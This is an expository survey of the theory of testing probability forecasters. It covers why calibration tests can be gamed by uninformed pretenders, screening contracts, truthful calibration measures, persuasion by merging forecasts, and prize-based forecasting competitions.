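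The proof follows Hart's proof for calibration, in which he found a good reply to each of the rainmaker's plans and then applied the minimax theorem. In Sandroni's version, finding the reply needs no calculation. Any plan the rainmaker might reveal is itself a climate, even if it is a lottery over other plans. A forecaster who knows the plan can report its probabilities, and she is then likely to pass because the test is likely to pass anyone who reports the true probabilities. A 1953 version of the minimax theorem by Fan, which allows forecasts to take any value from 0 to 1, completes the proof. The pretender can therefore pass because the test protects honest experts, and lowering their risk of failing also lowers hers.

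Proper scores do not get around the theorem. As Foster and Vohra point out, the evaluator would have to know in advance what score the true probabilities would earn, which is the pass mark that was missing earlier. Comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score her own reports imply, which is the average of *r*(1 − *r*), does not solve the problem either. Someone who says 50% every day would pass without knowing anything about the weather, because her reports imply a score of 0.25 and she gets exactly 0.25 whether or not it rains.

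Keeping the test secret helps only a little. Suppose the evaluator draws a test at random from several that would each pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The random test would also pass that forecaster, so a forecaster who knows the odds of the draw can manipulate it. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) proves a version of this for infinite records. It also notes that no single method can pass all such tests, so the evaluator keeps some advantage if the forecaster can't guess the odds.

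### Tests without a deadline

False forecasts have more time to go wrong if the evaluator is willing to wait. In 2008 Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests that can fail a forecaster only on some particular day, however late, and found that these are manipulable too. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) extends the result to verdicts that depend on the whole infinite record, such as whether the forecasts are calibrated in the limit. The theorem covers every Borel test, meaning any test built from finite records by countably many steps of "and", "or" and "not". A pretender can pass such a test with a probability as close as she likes to the one it guarantees informed forecasters.

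Shmaya relies on a theorem about infinite games that Martin proved in 1998. Fan's theorem doesn't apply here, because two records that agree for a million days can still lead to opposite verdicts. Shmaya also constructs a test outside the Borel class that nobody can manipulate, but the construction needs the axiom of choice. In some versions of set theory without that axiom, his impossibility theorem holds for every test.

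Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, reached a parallel result by treating a test as a betting strategy. A sceptic starts with one unit of money, may never go into debt, and bets at the odds the forecasts imply. If the forecast probability of rain is *p*, a bet that pays one unit if it rains costs *p*, so he gains 1 − *p* if it rains and loses *p* if it stays dry. The forecaster fails if the sceptic's wealth grows without limit. One sceptic can run many tests at once by splitting his money between strategies, because his total wealth grows without limit if the money in any one of them does. These can include tests unrelated to calibration, such as whether the errors shrink at the rate probability theory predicts.

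Each day the sceptic says how his bet will depend on the forecast, and the forecaster then chooses her forecast, which she may do at random. Suppose he will bet one unit on rain if she says less than 50%, and one unit against rain if she says 50% or more. She can draw 49% or 50% with equal probability. If it rains, he gains 0.51 or loses 0.50, and if it stays dry, he loses 0.49 or gains 0.50. In both cases his expected gain is only 0.005. She can make it smaller by using forecasts that are closer together, and by narrowing the gap from day to day she can keep his total expected gain below any positive limit. This argument needs the minimax theorem only for a small game each day, and it doesn't assume that any probabilities govern the weather.

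Vovk, Takemura and Shafer showed in 2005 that the forecaster doesn't have to randomise if the sceptic's bet changes continuously with her forecast. Either he bets nothing at some forecast, and she announces it, or he always bets on the same side. If he always bets on rain, she says 100% and he can't win anything. Vovk and Shafer find it awkward to call such forecasts predictions, since they succeed whatever happens, and suggest calling them descriptions of the past.

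### Asking for the whole theory

The tests in Shmaya's theorem use only the forecasts that the forecaster makes as the weather unfolds. Dawid argued that we should judge forecasts this way, and called this the prequential principle. Under this principle, if Monday was dry, it doesn't matter what the forecaster would have said after a wet Monday. Many ordinary statistical tests, including calibration tests, satisfy the principle.

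An evaluator could instead ask the forecaster for her whole theory before the first day, that is, her probabilities for every day after every possible history. This doesn't prevent manipulation if the test has a deadline. Sandroni's argument still applies, because naming the true climate remains a good reply to any plan the rainmaker reveals. But if the evaluator also drops the deadline, some tests can no longer be manipulated.

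A simplified version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test shows why. The evaluator picks a day *t* late enough that, under the forecaster's theory, there is at most a 5% chance that every day up to *t* is dry and it rains at some later time. The forecaster fails if this happens. Such a day always exists, because the probability of this event falls towards zero as *t* increases, since no record can be dry for ever and also contain rain. If her theory is a fair coin toss every day, the first suitable *t* is day 5, since the probability of five dry days is about 3%. If her theory gives rain a 10% chance every day, it is day 29.

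An informed forecaster fails this test with a probability of at most 5%. A pretender can draw her theory at random, but this also makes *t* random, and some day is late enough that *t* almost certainly comes before it. If the weather stays dry until that day and then it rains, she almost certainly fails, so no method guarantees her a pass. The minimax theorem does not apply here, just as it does not apply to a game where two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. A player who knows the probabilities of the other's choices can almost always win by naming a large enough number, so neither player has a safe strategy.

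To find *t*, the evaluator must know what the theory implies about the endless future after a long dry spell, which tomorrow's forecast doesn't reveal. This information matters because, as Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2008, a test remains manipulable if the decision to fail a forecaster on a given day uses only her theory's predictions up to that day, even if the evaluator can also see its predictions for histories that didn't happen.

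Dekel and Feinberg found the first tests of this kind in 2006. To show that nobody could manipulate them, they assumed the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the theory is a fair coin and the weather follows a simple repeating pattern, nobody can work out whether the theory fails Dekel and Feinberg's test. Their own test doesn't need the continuum hypothesis, and its verdict in this example is easy to work out. It extends the dry-spell idea to an infinite list of sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. Whatever the weather has been so far, it can therefore continue in a way that almost certainly exposes a given pretender.

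These tests remove the pretender's guarantee of passing, but they don't make her likely to fail. In the dry-spell test, she could announce a one-in-a-million chance of rain each day, and the evaluator would have to see about three million dry days before being able to fail her. Olszewski and Sandroni say they don't claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail. They also cite a general limit that applies to any test that passes forecasters who report the true odds. If the evaluator thinks only a finite list of climates is possible, a pretender who knows the list can make herself very likely to pass in every one of them.

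### Ruling out some climates

The impossibility theorems assume that the evaluator knows nothing about the climate, so the test must pass an honest expert in every possible climate. Suppose instead that everyone knows that rain has the same chance every day, independently of the past, but only the expert knows what that chance is. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give an obvious test for this case. A forecaster passes if she makes the same forecast every day and it equals the long-run frequency of rain. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, while a pretender has to guess the frequency in advance.

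The minimax argument fails here because a lottery over admissible climates is no longer an admissible climate. Suppose the rainmaker tosses a fair coin once to decide whether the chance of rain will be 20% every day or 80% every day. The right forecast for the first day is 50%. After one wet day it rises to 68%, because the 80% climate has become more likely. A forecaster who knows the rainmaker's plan would have to update her forecast this way, and the evaluator can fail anyone who does.

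The argument works again once lotteries are allowed. Such lotteries give the exchangeable climates, in which the probability of a record depends only on how many wet days it contains and not on their order. Sandroni and Shmaya show that with a fixed number of days, every test for exchangeable climates is manipulable, even though the evaluator knows a good deal about how the weather comes about. With an infinite record, however, they construct a test that can't be manipulated. The evaluator can then learn the chance of rain exactly from the long-run frequency. She can also infer the forecaster's whole theory without asking for it, because a theory in this class consists only of the odds the forecaster gives to each possible chance of rain, and those odds can be worked out from how the daily forecasts change. She can then apply Olszewski and Sandroni's test. A finite record isn't enough, even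 if it allows her to estimate the chance of rain as precisely as she likes.

Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein (2010) allow a broader class of climates, in which a forecaster can learn from the data and eventually has little left to learn. In their test, she names a date by which she will be able to predict future frequencies sharply. An expert who knows the climate can do this, but a pretender can't be sure of choosing a date that is late enough.

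Under any restriction of this kind, an expert who knows the true climate and reports it honestly may fail if the evaluator has ruled that climate out by mistake. Every competent meteorologist would fail the independent-days test, because wet days tend to follow wet days.

### Comparing forecasters

Evaluators often have to choose between several forecasters instead of passing or failing one. The obvious method is to multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and prefer the one with the largest product. For two forecasters, the ratio of their products is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores.

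Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that comparing two forecasters works if one of them knows the true probabilities. Within a fixed number of days, either the evaluator picks out the informed forecaster with high probability, or the other one has been making nearly the same forecasts. The test needs neither a theory in advance nor any knowledge of the climate.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn the likelihood ratio into a ranking. They multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, and score her by her product's share of the sum of the two products. They prove that this is essentially the only ranking with three properties. It ignores the forecasters' names, it doesn't strongly favour one forecaster when the other gave the observed record a much higher probability, and it gives each forecaster a chance of coming out ahead on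 events she considered much more likely than her rival did. They stress that a high rank doesn't show that a forecaster is an expert. In their example the chance of rain is always 50%, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If five of the first ten days are wet, the first forecaster's share is already over 99%, although her probability is wrong every day.

Sometimes the evaluator has to stay undecided. If two forecasters disagree for ten days and agree forever afterwards, only those ten days of weather can help tell them apart. An earlier paper by Kavaler and Smorodinsky, *On comparison of expert* (2017), proves that even with an infinite record, an evaluator can't always choose between two forecasters without risking choosing the wrong one.

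Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration. The evaluator groups the days by what all the forecasters said and checks each forecaster's calibration within every group. Suppose that it rains every other day, one forecaster always says 50%, and another correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. It always rains on the days when they say 50% and 100%, so the first forecaster fails. Someone who reports the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. If such a person is present, a pretender can pass only in a set of climates that is small in a topological sense, which again doesn't measure how likely those climates are.

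These results depend on the rival being informed. If the pretender knows how her rival makes forecasts and how the evaluator will compare them, the rival and the comparison form a known test, and Foster and Vohra note that the earlier theorems apply to it. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that if nobody is informed, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that pass the comparison, however the data turn out. An evaluator can therefore identify the expert in a group that contains one, but can't tell by comparison alone whether a group contains one.

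### Making the trick hard to compute

Sandroni's proof shows that a manipulating method exists but not how to find it. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) used this gap to construct a test that is quick to run but that a pretender can pass only if she can factor large numbers. No known method for ordinary computers does this efficiently, and many encryption systems rely on that difficulty.

The evaluator reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a large number in binary, followed by a list of its possible factors. If the listed factors are correct, the evaluator fails any forecaster who didn't give them a high probability. An informed forecaster has no trouble, because she knows the probabilities that govern the sequence. A pretender has to factor the number herself before the list appears.

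This shows that cheating can be much harder than testing, but the example depends on outcomes that list the factors of large numbers, which weather doesn't do. The result offers evaluators little protection with the tests they actually use, since a pretender can fake calibration on those with a short table of past errors. Foster and Vohra conclude, more modestly, that evaluators should be suspicious of a forecaster who uses a vastly more complicated method to pass a simple test.

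### Contracts instead of tests

The evaluator could also offer a contract that an informed forecaster would accept and a pretender would refuse. Olszewski and Sandroni combine a test with a reward for taking part and a larger penalty for failing. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 10, and informed forecasters fail at most 5% of the time. An informed forecaster then expects to gain at least 0.5 and accepts. A pretender who judges every gamble by its worst case also accepts if she can manipulate the test, because she then fails at most 5% of the time, whatever the weather. If the test is nonmanipulable, she refuses, because on some sequence of weather she would almost certainly fail and lose 9 overall. A less pessimistic pretender might still accept, since that sequence may be extremely unlikely.

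In 2007 Olszewski and Sandroni proved that no contract can separate experts from pretenders if experts may hold any probabilities. To see why, suppose an evaluator pays a fixed fee minus the Brier loss for a single rain forecast. An informed forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, so she will accept only if the fee is at least 0.25. But then a pretender can also accept and say 50%, because his loss will be exactly 0.25 whether or not it rains, and the fee will cover it.

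*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen, Lambert and Reingold, 2011) shows that a contract can screen out pretenders when the admissible probabilities have a suitable gap. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, each equally likely, but only the expert knows which. Her expected loss is 0.16 in either case, so she accepts a contract that pays 0.20 minus her loss. A pretender's best report is 50%, which has an expected loss of 0.25, so the pretender refuses. The contract works because the average of the admissible probabilities is not admissible. If the true chance could also be 50%, an expert who knew it was 50% would refuse too, since her forecast would be no better than the pretender's.

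With two forecasters, the evaluator can do without such a gap. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose paying each forecaster the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster can't expect to do worse than her rival, so she expects at least the bonus. An uninformed forecaster who considers the worst case assumes that her rival knows the truth. If she thinks the chance of rain could be 20% or 80%, her safest report is 50%, which loses her 0.09 on average, so she refuses the contract if the bonus is smaller than that. The evaluator has to fit the bonus to the chances that the uninformed forecaster considers plausible. That forecaster must also think her rival may be informed, because two pretenders who are sure of making the same forecast can both collect the bonus.

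In all these contracts, expertise is something a person already has. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead define an expert as someone who can find out more, and this changes the answer. Under their contract, the forecaster receives a fixed sum, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens.

In their example, there are two possible models of an event, one giving it a probability of 75% and the other 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. The payment is 7.5, the penalty is 16 and the study costs 1. A pretender who thinks both models equally likely will pay the penalty half the time, so she expects to lose 0.5 and refuses. An expert with the same beliefs runs the study and names the outcome that it makes less likely, which reduces her chance of paying the penalty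 to 3/8. She expects 7.5 − 6 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. Experts who lean strongly towards one model accept without running the study.

But pretenders who lean strongly towards one model also accept the contract, because they expect to avoid the penalty. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will also be acceptable to pretenders with certain beliefs. Their contract also requires forecasters who don't mind risk, and an evaluator who can impose large penalties and knows roughly how useful and how expensive the experts' research can be.

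### How much this matters in practice

The theorems make two extreme assumptions, which affect their practical force in different ways. One is that the evaluator must protect honest experts in every conceivable climate. Real evaluators know more about the climate than this assumes, and would accept the risk of failing an expert in a climate where the pattern of rain encoded the factors of large numbers. But excluding strange climates is not enough by itself to defeat the pretender. With a fixed number of days, Sandroni and Shmaya's version of the theorem still applies, subject to a technical condition, if every random mixture of the remaining climates is also one of them. The evaluator needs more specific knowledge, for instance that the chance of rain is the same every day.

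The other assumption is that the pretender wants a guarantee of passing the test in any weather. A real pretender would settle for passing in the weather she is likely to meet, which is easier. The assumption therefore makes the impossibility results stronger. It also makes the nonmanipulable tests weaker, because they rule out only the guarantee, and she might still pass in likely weather.

Passing a test is still evidence of knowledge if the forecaster didn't know the test or had no reason to manipulate it. The theorems are about forecasters who know the test and care only about passing it. A forecaster who chooses each forecast to offset her past errors may pass even though her forecasts stay far from the true probabilities, and a client who acts on them could lose money.

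Identifying experts may therefore be the wrong goal. Olszewski and Pęski (2011), in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, observe that the literature doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether a forecaster is an expert. Echenique and Shmaya (2007) start from the client's decisions. Their client already has beliefs and uses the likelihood ratio to decide when to act on a forecaster's theory instead of those beliefs. They prove that a forecaster who fools this test does no harm, because when the client adopts the theory, she does no worse than if she had kept her own beliefs.

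## Why would a forecaster who knows the truth misreport it to look calibrated?

An expert who reports the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, but real records are finite. If she correctly says 50% before each of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will miss 500 by about 13 on average. A calibration measure counts this chance deviation as her error. If she later gets a chance to offset it, she can look better calibrated by reporting a probability she knows is false.

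*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on one by Qiao and Valiant. Events come in blocks of three. The first event in each block is a coin landing heads, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows this, so her honest reports are 50%, 0% and 100%. After 1,000 blocks, her reports of 0% and 100% have all been right, so her whole calibration error, about 13 events, comes from the coin.

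She can remove this error by saying 50% for one more event in each block. If the coin lands heads, she says 50% for the second event, which can't happen. If it lands tails, she says 50% for the third event, which is certain to happen. In each block, one of the two events she gives 50% happens and the other doesn't, so exactly half of her 50% events happen overall. Her other reports are still 0% or 100% and correct, so her calibration error is zero.

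The trick shows up in the Brier score because each false report of 50% adds 0.25 to her loss, doubling the total from 250 to 500. But cancelling can add much less loss. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all the coin tosses come first, then all the impossible events, then all the certain ones. The forecaster can report honestly until the tosses are over, then say 50% only as often as she needs to make up the difference between heads and tails. That takes about 25 false reports on average, which raises her total Brier loss from 250 to only about 256.

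### Two ways to measure calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap from Foster and Vohra's theorem:

expected calibration error = sum over all reported values *v* of (*n*(*v*)/*T*) × |*f*(*v*) − *v*|.

Here *n*(*v*) is the number of events she gave probability *v*, *f*(*v*) is the share of those events that happened, and *T* is the total number of events. Without the division by *T*, the formula gives the 13 events of the example.

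A forecaster can also lower her expected calibration error by being vague. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster almost never reports the same number twice, so each of her bins holds a single event and has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. Her expected calibration error is about 0.48 however long the record is. Someone who says 50% every time has an error of about 0.013 after 1,000 events.

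The smooth calibration error avoids this problem by letting opposite errors at nearby forecasts cancel. Each forecast value gets a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two values may differ by no more than the values themselves. Each outcome minus its forecast is multiplied by that forecast's weight, and the smooth calibration error is the largest average of these products that any permitted set of weights can produce. If it rains after a forecast of 49.9% and stays dry after one of 50.1%, the expected calibration error is 0.501, because each forecast has its own bin. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005, because the two forecasts must have almost the same weight and their errors nearly cancel.

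Smoothing doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the three-event example, the smooth error is still about 13 events for honest reports and zero for the forecaster who cancels. Misreporting can also lower her error when no event is certain. Suppose she faces a million fair coin tosses. Honest reports of 50% give a smooth error of about 400 events. If she reports 50.4% whenever heads have been more frequent than her reports implied, and 49.6% otherwise, her error falls to roughly 50 and her expected Brier loss hardly changes. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster can make this kind of gain on any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Over *T* such events, she can keep her smooth error to a power of log *T*, compared with order √*T* for honest reports.

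### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues set out three requirements for a calibration measure, stated here for the total penalty over *T* events.

- A measure is complete if accurate forecasts get a small penalty. Predicting every outcome with certainty and being right must cost nothing, and if all events have the same probability, reporting it must cost an amount that grows more slowly than *T*.
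- A measure is sound if bad forecasts get a large penalty. Being certain and wrong every time, or always reporting the same wrong probability, must cost an amount proportional to *T*.
- A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities can't do much better than report them. Formally, her expected penalty for honesty must be at most α times the lowest expected penalty that any strategy can achieve, plus β. If α = 1 and β = 0, the measure is perfectly truthful.

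Truthfulness alone doesn't make a measure useful, since a measure that is always zero is truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures and found none that met all three requirements. The table gives the largest gaps they report. In it, the distance from calibration is the total amount by which a forecaster would have to change her reports to be perfectly calibrated, and U-calibration measures the harm to people who act on the forecasts.

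| Measure | Complete | Sound | Penalty for the best strategy, in a bad case for honesty | Penalty for honesty in the same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | yes | yes | 0 | proportional to *T* |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | yes | yes | 0 | of order √*T* |
| U-calibration | yes | yes | constant | of order √*T* |
| Proper scores | no | yes | honesty is always best | honesty is always best |
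| Subsampled smooth calibration error | yes | yes | within a constant factor of honesty | within a constant factor of the best |

Proper scores are perfectly truthful by definition, but they aren't complete and have no pass mark, because even correct reports of 50% on fair coins receive a total penalty proportional to *T*, the number of forecasts.

### Scoring a random subset

The last row of the table shows the fix that Haghtalab and colleagues propose. The evaluator tosses a coin for each event to decide whether to keep it, then computes the smooth calibration error of the events she keeps. The penalty is the average of this error over all possible outcomes of the coin tosses.

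A forecaster can cancel an error only if the evaluator counts both the error and the report that offsets it. In each block of the three-event example, an honest forecaster has an error of half an event if the evaluator keeps the coin toss, which happens half of the time. A forecaster who cancels has the same error if the evaluator keeps exactly one of her two 50% events, which also happens half of the time. Both have an expected penalty of about 8.9 events, so her false reports don't lower her expected penalty.

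The forecaster still has some incentive to misreport when she can cancel the imbalance between heads and tails with fewer false reports. If all the tosses come first and she then misreports only enough to offset the final difference, her expected penalty is about 6.4 events, compared with 8.9 if she reports honestly. These false reports remove the imbalance in the full record, so the remaining penalty comes from the evaluator's draw.

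Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the probabilities and however the events depend on each other. The proof compares both penalties with *V*, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all events, which measures how unpredictable the events are. When the events are independent and *V* is not tiny, an honest forecaster's penalty is at most of order √*V*. No strategy can achieve a lower order, because any report on an event with probability *p* misses the outcome by at least one half with probability at least *p*(1 − *p*). The random draw turns these misses into noise, which the forecaster can't cancel because she doesn't know which events will count.

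A low penalty still isn't evidence of expertise. An uninformed forecaster can keep it to order √*T* in any weather, without even randomising.

### When the measure is the harm to users

U-calibration measures forecasts by the regret of the people who act on them. A user's regret is how much more she lost by trusting the forecasts than she would have lost by acting every day on the single forecast that was best in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user with bounded losses.

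A proper score rewards honesty only if the evaluator fixes it in advance. Each user's losses form a proper score, but U-calibration selects the worst-off user after the record is complete. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, identify two reasons to misreport that result from this, and show that scoring a random subset removes neither.

One reason is to hedge against bad luck. Suppose the chance of rain is 25% on half of the days and 75% on the others, and by bad luck it rains on 27% of the "25%" days. A user who wants an umbrella whenever the chance is above 26% left it at home on those days, and would have done better to carry it every day. If the forecaster had said 40% and 60% instead, this user would have carried it every day and had no regret. Users with thresholds between 40% and 60% could still tell the two kinds of day apart, and short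 of very unusual weather, nobody would have any regret. A user with a threshold of 30% would now carry an umbrella on days when she shouldn't, but U-calibration doesn't count this loss because it compares her only with someone who treats all days alike.

The other reason is that decisions change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, then rises after each wet day and falls after each dry one, with each step half the size of the last. Later steps are too small to undo an earlier one, so the probability approaches a limit above the forecast for every wet day and below the forecast for every dry day. A user whose threshold equals that limit will carry an umbrella on exactly the dry days. An honest forecaster's U-calibration error is therefore proportional to *T*. If the steps are tiny, someone who always says 50% is almost exactly right and keeps the error to order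 √*T*.

Qiao and Zhao prove that any calibration measure with two properties will sometimes favor misreporting. The first is that predicting 50% for each of *T* fair coin flips receives a penalty of at most order √*T*. The second is that the measure is never much smaller than the largest regret among people who act on the forecasts. For some distribution of outcomes, such a measure gives truthful forecasts a penalty proportional to *T*, while another strategy receives a penalty of only order √*T*.

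Qiao and Zhao's own measure, step calibration, penalizes the hedging. For each threshold, it adds up outcome minus report over all days with a report at or below that threshold, and takes the largest absolute total. In the umbrella example with 1,000 days, the 500 days with a report of 40% should have had 200 wet days but had only 135, an error of 65. If events are independent and the evaluator also scores random subsets, honest reporting scores within a constant factor of the best strategy. For dependent events, they have to assume that a little random noise disturbs each probability, which spoils arrangements that rely on extremely fine differences. The guarantee weakens slowly as the noise gets smaller.

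### A perfectly truthful measure for a batch of forecasts

A forecaster who submits all her reports before seeing any outcome can't adjust them in response to bad luck. She can still gain by being vague, for example when she is scored by expected calibration error. Hartline and colleagues found a measure that completely removes this incentive if the events are independent.

To compute the averaged two-bin calibration error, the evaluator picks a boundary *q* at random between 0 and 1 and puts the reports below *q* in one bin and the rest in another. In each bin, she adds up report minus outcome and squares the total. She then adds the two squares, divides by *T*², and averages over all possible boundaries.

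For a given bin, the expected square is

(sum of *r* − *p*)² + sum of *p*(1 − *p*),

where both sums run over the events in the bin. The first part is zero if she reports the truth. The second part comes from luck, and when the evaluator adds up the bins, every event contributes its *p*(1 − *p*) exactly once, whichever bin it is in. The forecaster can therefore gain nothing by moving events between bins. The more usual squared error divides each bin's square by the number of events in it, so the luck counts for less in large bins and she gains by pooling her forecasts.

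Suppose there are 100 events, each equally likely to have a true probability of 20% or 80%, and the forecaster can tell which.

| Reports | Expected calibration error | Averaged two-bin error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (20% or 80%) | about 0.045 | 0.0016 |
| Always 50% | about 0.040 | 0.0025 |

The forecaster who ignores what she knows gets a lower expected calibration error than the honest one, but a higher two-bin error. The two-bin error is also complete, sound and quick to compute. But the proof requires independent events and reports fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover daily weather forecasts.

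*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to events with more than two outcomes, such as which of several objects a picture shows. Evaluators of image classifiers often check only the probability given to the top answer, which gives forecasters another way to cheat. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and certainly doesn't show a horse. An honest answer of 50% for the cat has a squared error of 0.25 whichever animal the picture shows. A forecaster who puts just over a third on "horse" and splits the rest between the other two has an error of only about 0.11, because the evaluator now checks the horse. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong top answers.

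They also tested whether truthfulness matters when nobody is trying to cheat. They compared versions of a small neural network trained on different parts of a collection of images in 100 categories. Under the usual calibration error for the top answer, the better predictors looked better or worse calibrated than the weaker ones depending on whether the evaluator used 5 bins or 2,000. Under the truthful errors, the trend stayed the same as the number of bins changed. With many bins, chance adds more to the error of a model whose forecasts are spread out than to that of a model whose forecasts are all similar, so changing the number of bins can reverse a ranking even if the forecasts stay the same.

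### Why perfect truthfulness fails day by day

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a perfectly truthful measure exists for forecasts made one at a time. Gokul and colleagues have proved that no such measure can also be complete and sound. They use a slightly stronger version of those two requirements, which covers forecasters who report several different values.

The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose there are 50 days on which rain has a 50% chance, followed by 50 days on which it is certain. With a probability of about one in 10^15, the first 50 days are all dry. An honest forecaster then has 50 forecasts of 50% with no rain, followed by 50 correct forecasts of 100%. If she keeps forecasting 50% instead, it rains on exactly half of her 50% days and her record looks perfectly calibrated. Over a long enough record, a complete and sound measure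 must give this dishonest record a lower error than the honest one. A forecaster who misreports only in this case therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

For calibration measures that depend on the order of events, Gokul and colleagues change a calibrated record one event at a time until it is miscalibrated. The expected error must rise at some step, and they build a sequence of independent events in which a forecaster at that step gains by misreporting.

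The gain can be extremely small, since it may arise only after a very unlikely history. Gokul and colleagues use this to construct a measure that comes very close to being truthful:

penalty = (smooth calibration error per event − allowance, or zero if that is negative) + weight × average Brier loss.

The allowance and the weight both shrink towards zero as the record gets longer. The allowance covers ordinary bad luck, so an honest forecaster's penalty is nearly always just the Brier part, which no other strategy can lower. In a long record, her expected penalty exceeds the lowest achievable penalty by an almost exponentially small fraction.

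One permitted choice is to set both the allowance and the weight to *T*^(−1/4), which is about 0.135 for the 3,000 events of the opening example. The smooth error is about 0.004 per event for the honest forecaster and zero for the one who cancels. Both are below the allowance, so neither forecaster is penalized for miscalibration. The Brier part is twice as high for the one who cancels, so the honest forecaster clearly does better.

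The drawback is a less sensitive test of calibration. A forecaster whose reports are all ten percentage points too high also stays within the 13.5-point allowance, so only the lightly weighted Brier part penalizes her. After a million events, the allowance is still about three points. If it shrank faster, the test would detect her bias sooner, but the guarantee of truthfulness would be weaker.

### Passing the test while saying less

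So far the forecaster has wanted only a low calibration error. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who cares what her client does, such as a financial analyst who earns a commission when he buys. The client knows nothing about how the events come about. He checks her calibration each day and trusts her forecasts as long as she passes. If she fails, he ignores her until she passes again, and she loses more from being ignored than she could gain by failing.

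In one weather example, each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, so the true chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half. The expert can say "60%" on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and "40%" on the rest. It then rains on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of the days she calls 60%, and by the same arithmetic on 40% of the others. She passes the calibration test although she has hidden much of what she knows.

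Jain and Perchet prove that a calibration test allows only this kind of merging in the long run, if the process behind the events is stable over time. The forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the true probabilities, which means she can pool portions of the days with different true probabilities and give each pool its average. The overall average stays at 50%, and the forecasts can only move closer together. With true values of 20% and 80%, she can't regularly say 10% or 90%.

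Merging can raise her commission a lot. Suppose the client buys umbrellas to resell that day whenever she forecasts at least a 60% chance of rain, his break-even point. If she is honest, he buys on half of the days. If she instead says "60%" on all the 80% days and half of the 20% days, it rains on exactly 60% of the days with that forecast, and he buys on three quarters of all days. Her commission rises by 50%, but he only breaks even, so he gains nothing from her forecasts.

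| Strategy | Forecasts (share of days) | Passes in the long run? | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% (1/2), 20% (1/2) | yes | 0.16 |
| Merging for the commission | 60% (3/4), 20% (1/4) | yes | 0.22 |
| Merging towards the middle | 60% (1/2), 40% (1/2) | yes | 0.24 |
| Exaggerating | 100% (1/2), 0% (1/2) | no | 0.20 |

The client's test rejects the exaggerated forecasts but accepts both sets of merged ones, although these have worse Brier scores. A better calibration measure wouldn't help the client much. Merged forecasts are calibrated, so under the version of completeness that Gokul and colleagues use, the penalty for them must shrink to zero as the record grows. Even with a perfectly truthful measure, the expert would have almost no reason to refuse the commission once the record is long.

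The most the expert can earn is what she could earn by publicly committing in advance to a rule for turning true probabilities into forecasts. Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, and they usually have to assume that the expert can bind herself to such a rule. Here the calibration test replaces that commitment. The result assumes that the client's tolerance for error shrinks slowly enough for an honest expert to pass the test on nearly all days.

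An uninformed expert can also pass the test, but her guaranteed earnings are lower. Jain and Perchet show that when the weather follows an unknown pattern of this type, she can secure roughly what she would earn by always announcing the long-run frequency. In the umbrella example, that frequency is 50%, and the client never buys at that forecast. Her better-informed colleague makes the sale on three days out of four, so knowledge helps an expert exploit the test even though she doesn't need it to pass.

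The client may never notice. Buying every day would have lost him money, and never buying would have left him no better off, so he has no regret about trusting her. Dropping the test and learning from his own results may not protect him either. Jain and Perchet show that if he uses a common type of learning rule, one that rarely chooses an action that has clearly done worse than another so far, the informed expert can secure at least as much as she could under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

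## What happens when the best score wins a prize?

A forecaster who is paid according to her Brier score does best by reporting her true beliefs. Most forecasting competitions instead rank contestants by total score and reward only those at the top. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

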